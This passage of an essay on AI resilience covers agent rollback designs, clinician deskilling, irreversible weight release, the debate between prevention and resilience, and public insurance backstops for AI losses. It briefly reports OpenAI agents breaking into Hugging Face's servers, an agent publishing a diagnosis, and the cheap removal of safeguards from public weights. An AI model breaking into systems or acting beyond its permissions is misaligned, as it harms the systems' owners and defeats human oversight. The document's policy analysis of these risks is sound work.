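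Some newer designs address these problems. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but keeps a record of earlier attempts, so the agent has a chance to avoid repeating a mistake. Another approach in the survey holds irreversible actions in an outbox until the task is ready to commit. Until then, a payment can be cancelled, which is much easier than recovering it after it has been sent.

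### Whether people can still do the work

A manual fallback also depends on people who remember how to do the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the difference.

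Lost skill reduces recovery capacity even if no staff leave. If the benefits agency's 500 reviewers had become half as fast, the 40-day repair would take 80 days. The agency could keep them in practice by giving them a small share of cases to decide without AI. This would cost money every year, and a manager looking for savings might mistake it for waste.

### What nobody can recover

No amount of recovery capacity will bring back a patient who died after bad advice, or make people forget a diagnosis that an agent published.

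Publishing or stealing an AI model's *weights* is another irreversible event. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can patch the model for everybody. If it publishes them, or a thief copies them, it can't recall them, so the correction delay for those copies never ends. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that people can cheaply remove some models' safeguards, especially when the weights are public.

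People can still reduce the harm from a released model by protecting its likely targets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview and released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

Mozilla had time to make those repairs because Anthropic restricted access to the model. If someone had published the weights first, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that day. Software is also a favorable case because one fix can protect millions of users within days, while protecting people against a new pathogen would take much longer.

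### Resilience and prevention

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and argue that it should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case two years earlier. It noted that many approaches to AI risk try to control which capabilities developers build and release, and proposed that society also improve its ability to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors resilience over restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience.

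I think the most convincing argument for resilience is that it works without an accurate forecast. A hospital that can operate on paper for a week is better prepared for a faulty agent, a cyberattack or a power cut, whichever comes first.

The case is weaker if AI changes too quickly for institutions to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption lags decades behind innovation in areas where safety matters. One of its examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Slow adoption gives a hospital time to build fallbacks for its own AI, but it protects less against other people's AI, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers.

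Others put prevention first. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project and links slowing the release of unsafe models to buying time for safer designs and regulation. The case for prevention is strongest for Yudkowsky's first critical try and for ruin in Taleb and colleagues' sense, because nobody would be left to recover.

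These positions conflict less than they seem. Suppose a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, and a government can afford to halve either the chance or the cost. Both options save $100 million a year in expected loss. If the failure would kill everyone, only the first option is available. The main disagreement is about how likely such failures are, and whether restrictions would prevent or only delay them. A delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, as Mozilla did.

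### Public backstops

Insurance can pay for repairs, but it doesn't prevent the harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 records of coding agents at work. More accurate premiums didn't reduce the worst losses, but controls such as sending risky actions for review cut the average of the worst 5% by 72%. The losses were estimated using fixed rules, not taken from real insurance claims.

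Private insurance also has limits, and insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Insurers similarly withdrew from terrorism coverage after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which grounded commercial flights and halted major construction projects because companies could no longer meet their insurance requirements. Congress responded in 2002 with a public *backstop*, a promise that the government will pay part of the losses that private insurers can't. Britain had created a terrorism backstop in 1993, after a Provisional IRA bombing campaign.

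CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* both prefer the older American system for nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under it, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If AI losses were divided the same way, the government would pay nothing toward a $5 billion loss and about $36.5 billion toward a $50 billion loss.

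The industry layer gives companies a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests the leading AI developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators have done. But there are few such developers, so each would owe a large share. If five split a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance coverage is limited to about $300 million.

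Some experts doubt that a backstop is necessary. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who consider fears about the insurability of AI exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a specialized market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because the government would never have to pay. This overlooks *moral hazard*. A company that expected the government to bear its losses might take more risks long before it needed a rescue. Making companies pay the first layers of any loss reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

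The law would also have to define which events qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses, until they settled in January 2024. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and who decides.

The two reports differ on timing. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but thinks Congress can't set the terms responsibly without data on losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues against waiting for losses to make the danger clearer. Data on ordinary incidents would help set the lower layers, but the first catastrophe could happen before there is any data on catastrophes, so stress scenarios are probably a better basis for the top layer.

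A backstop provides money, which is only part of recovery capacity. It could pay the wages of every reviewer the ten benefits agencies wanted to hire, but those reviewers would still need time to train. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a government could demand security measures and transparency in return for its promise to pay. The government could also require companies to keep separate backups, practise working without AI and agree in advance on how to share scarce specialists.
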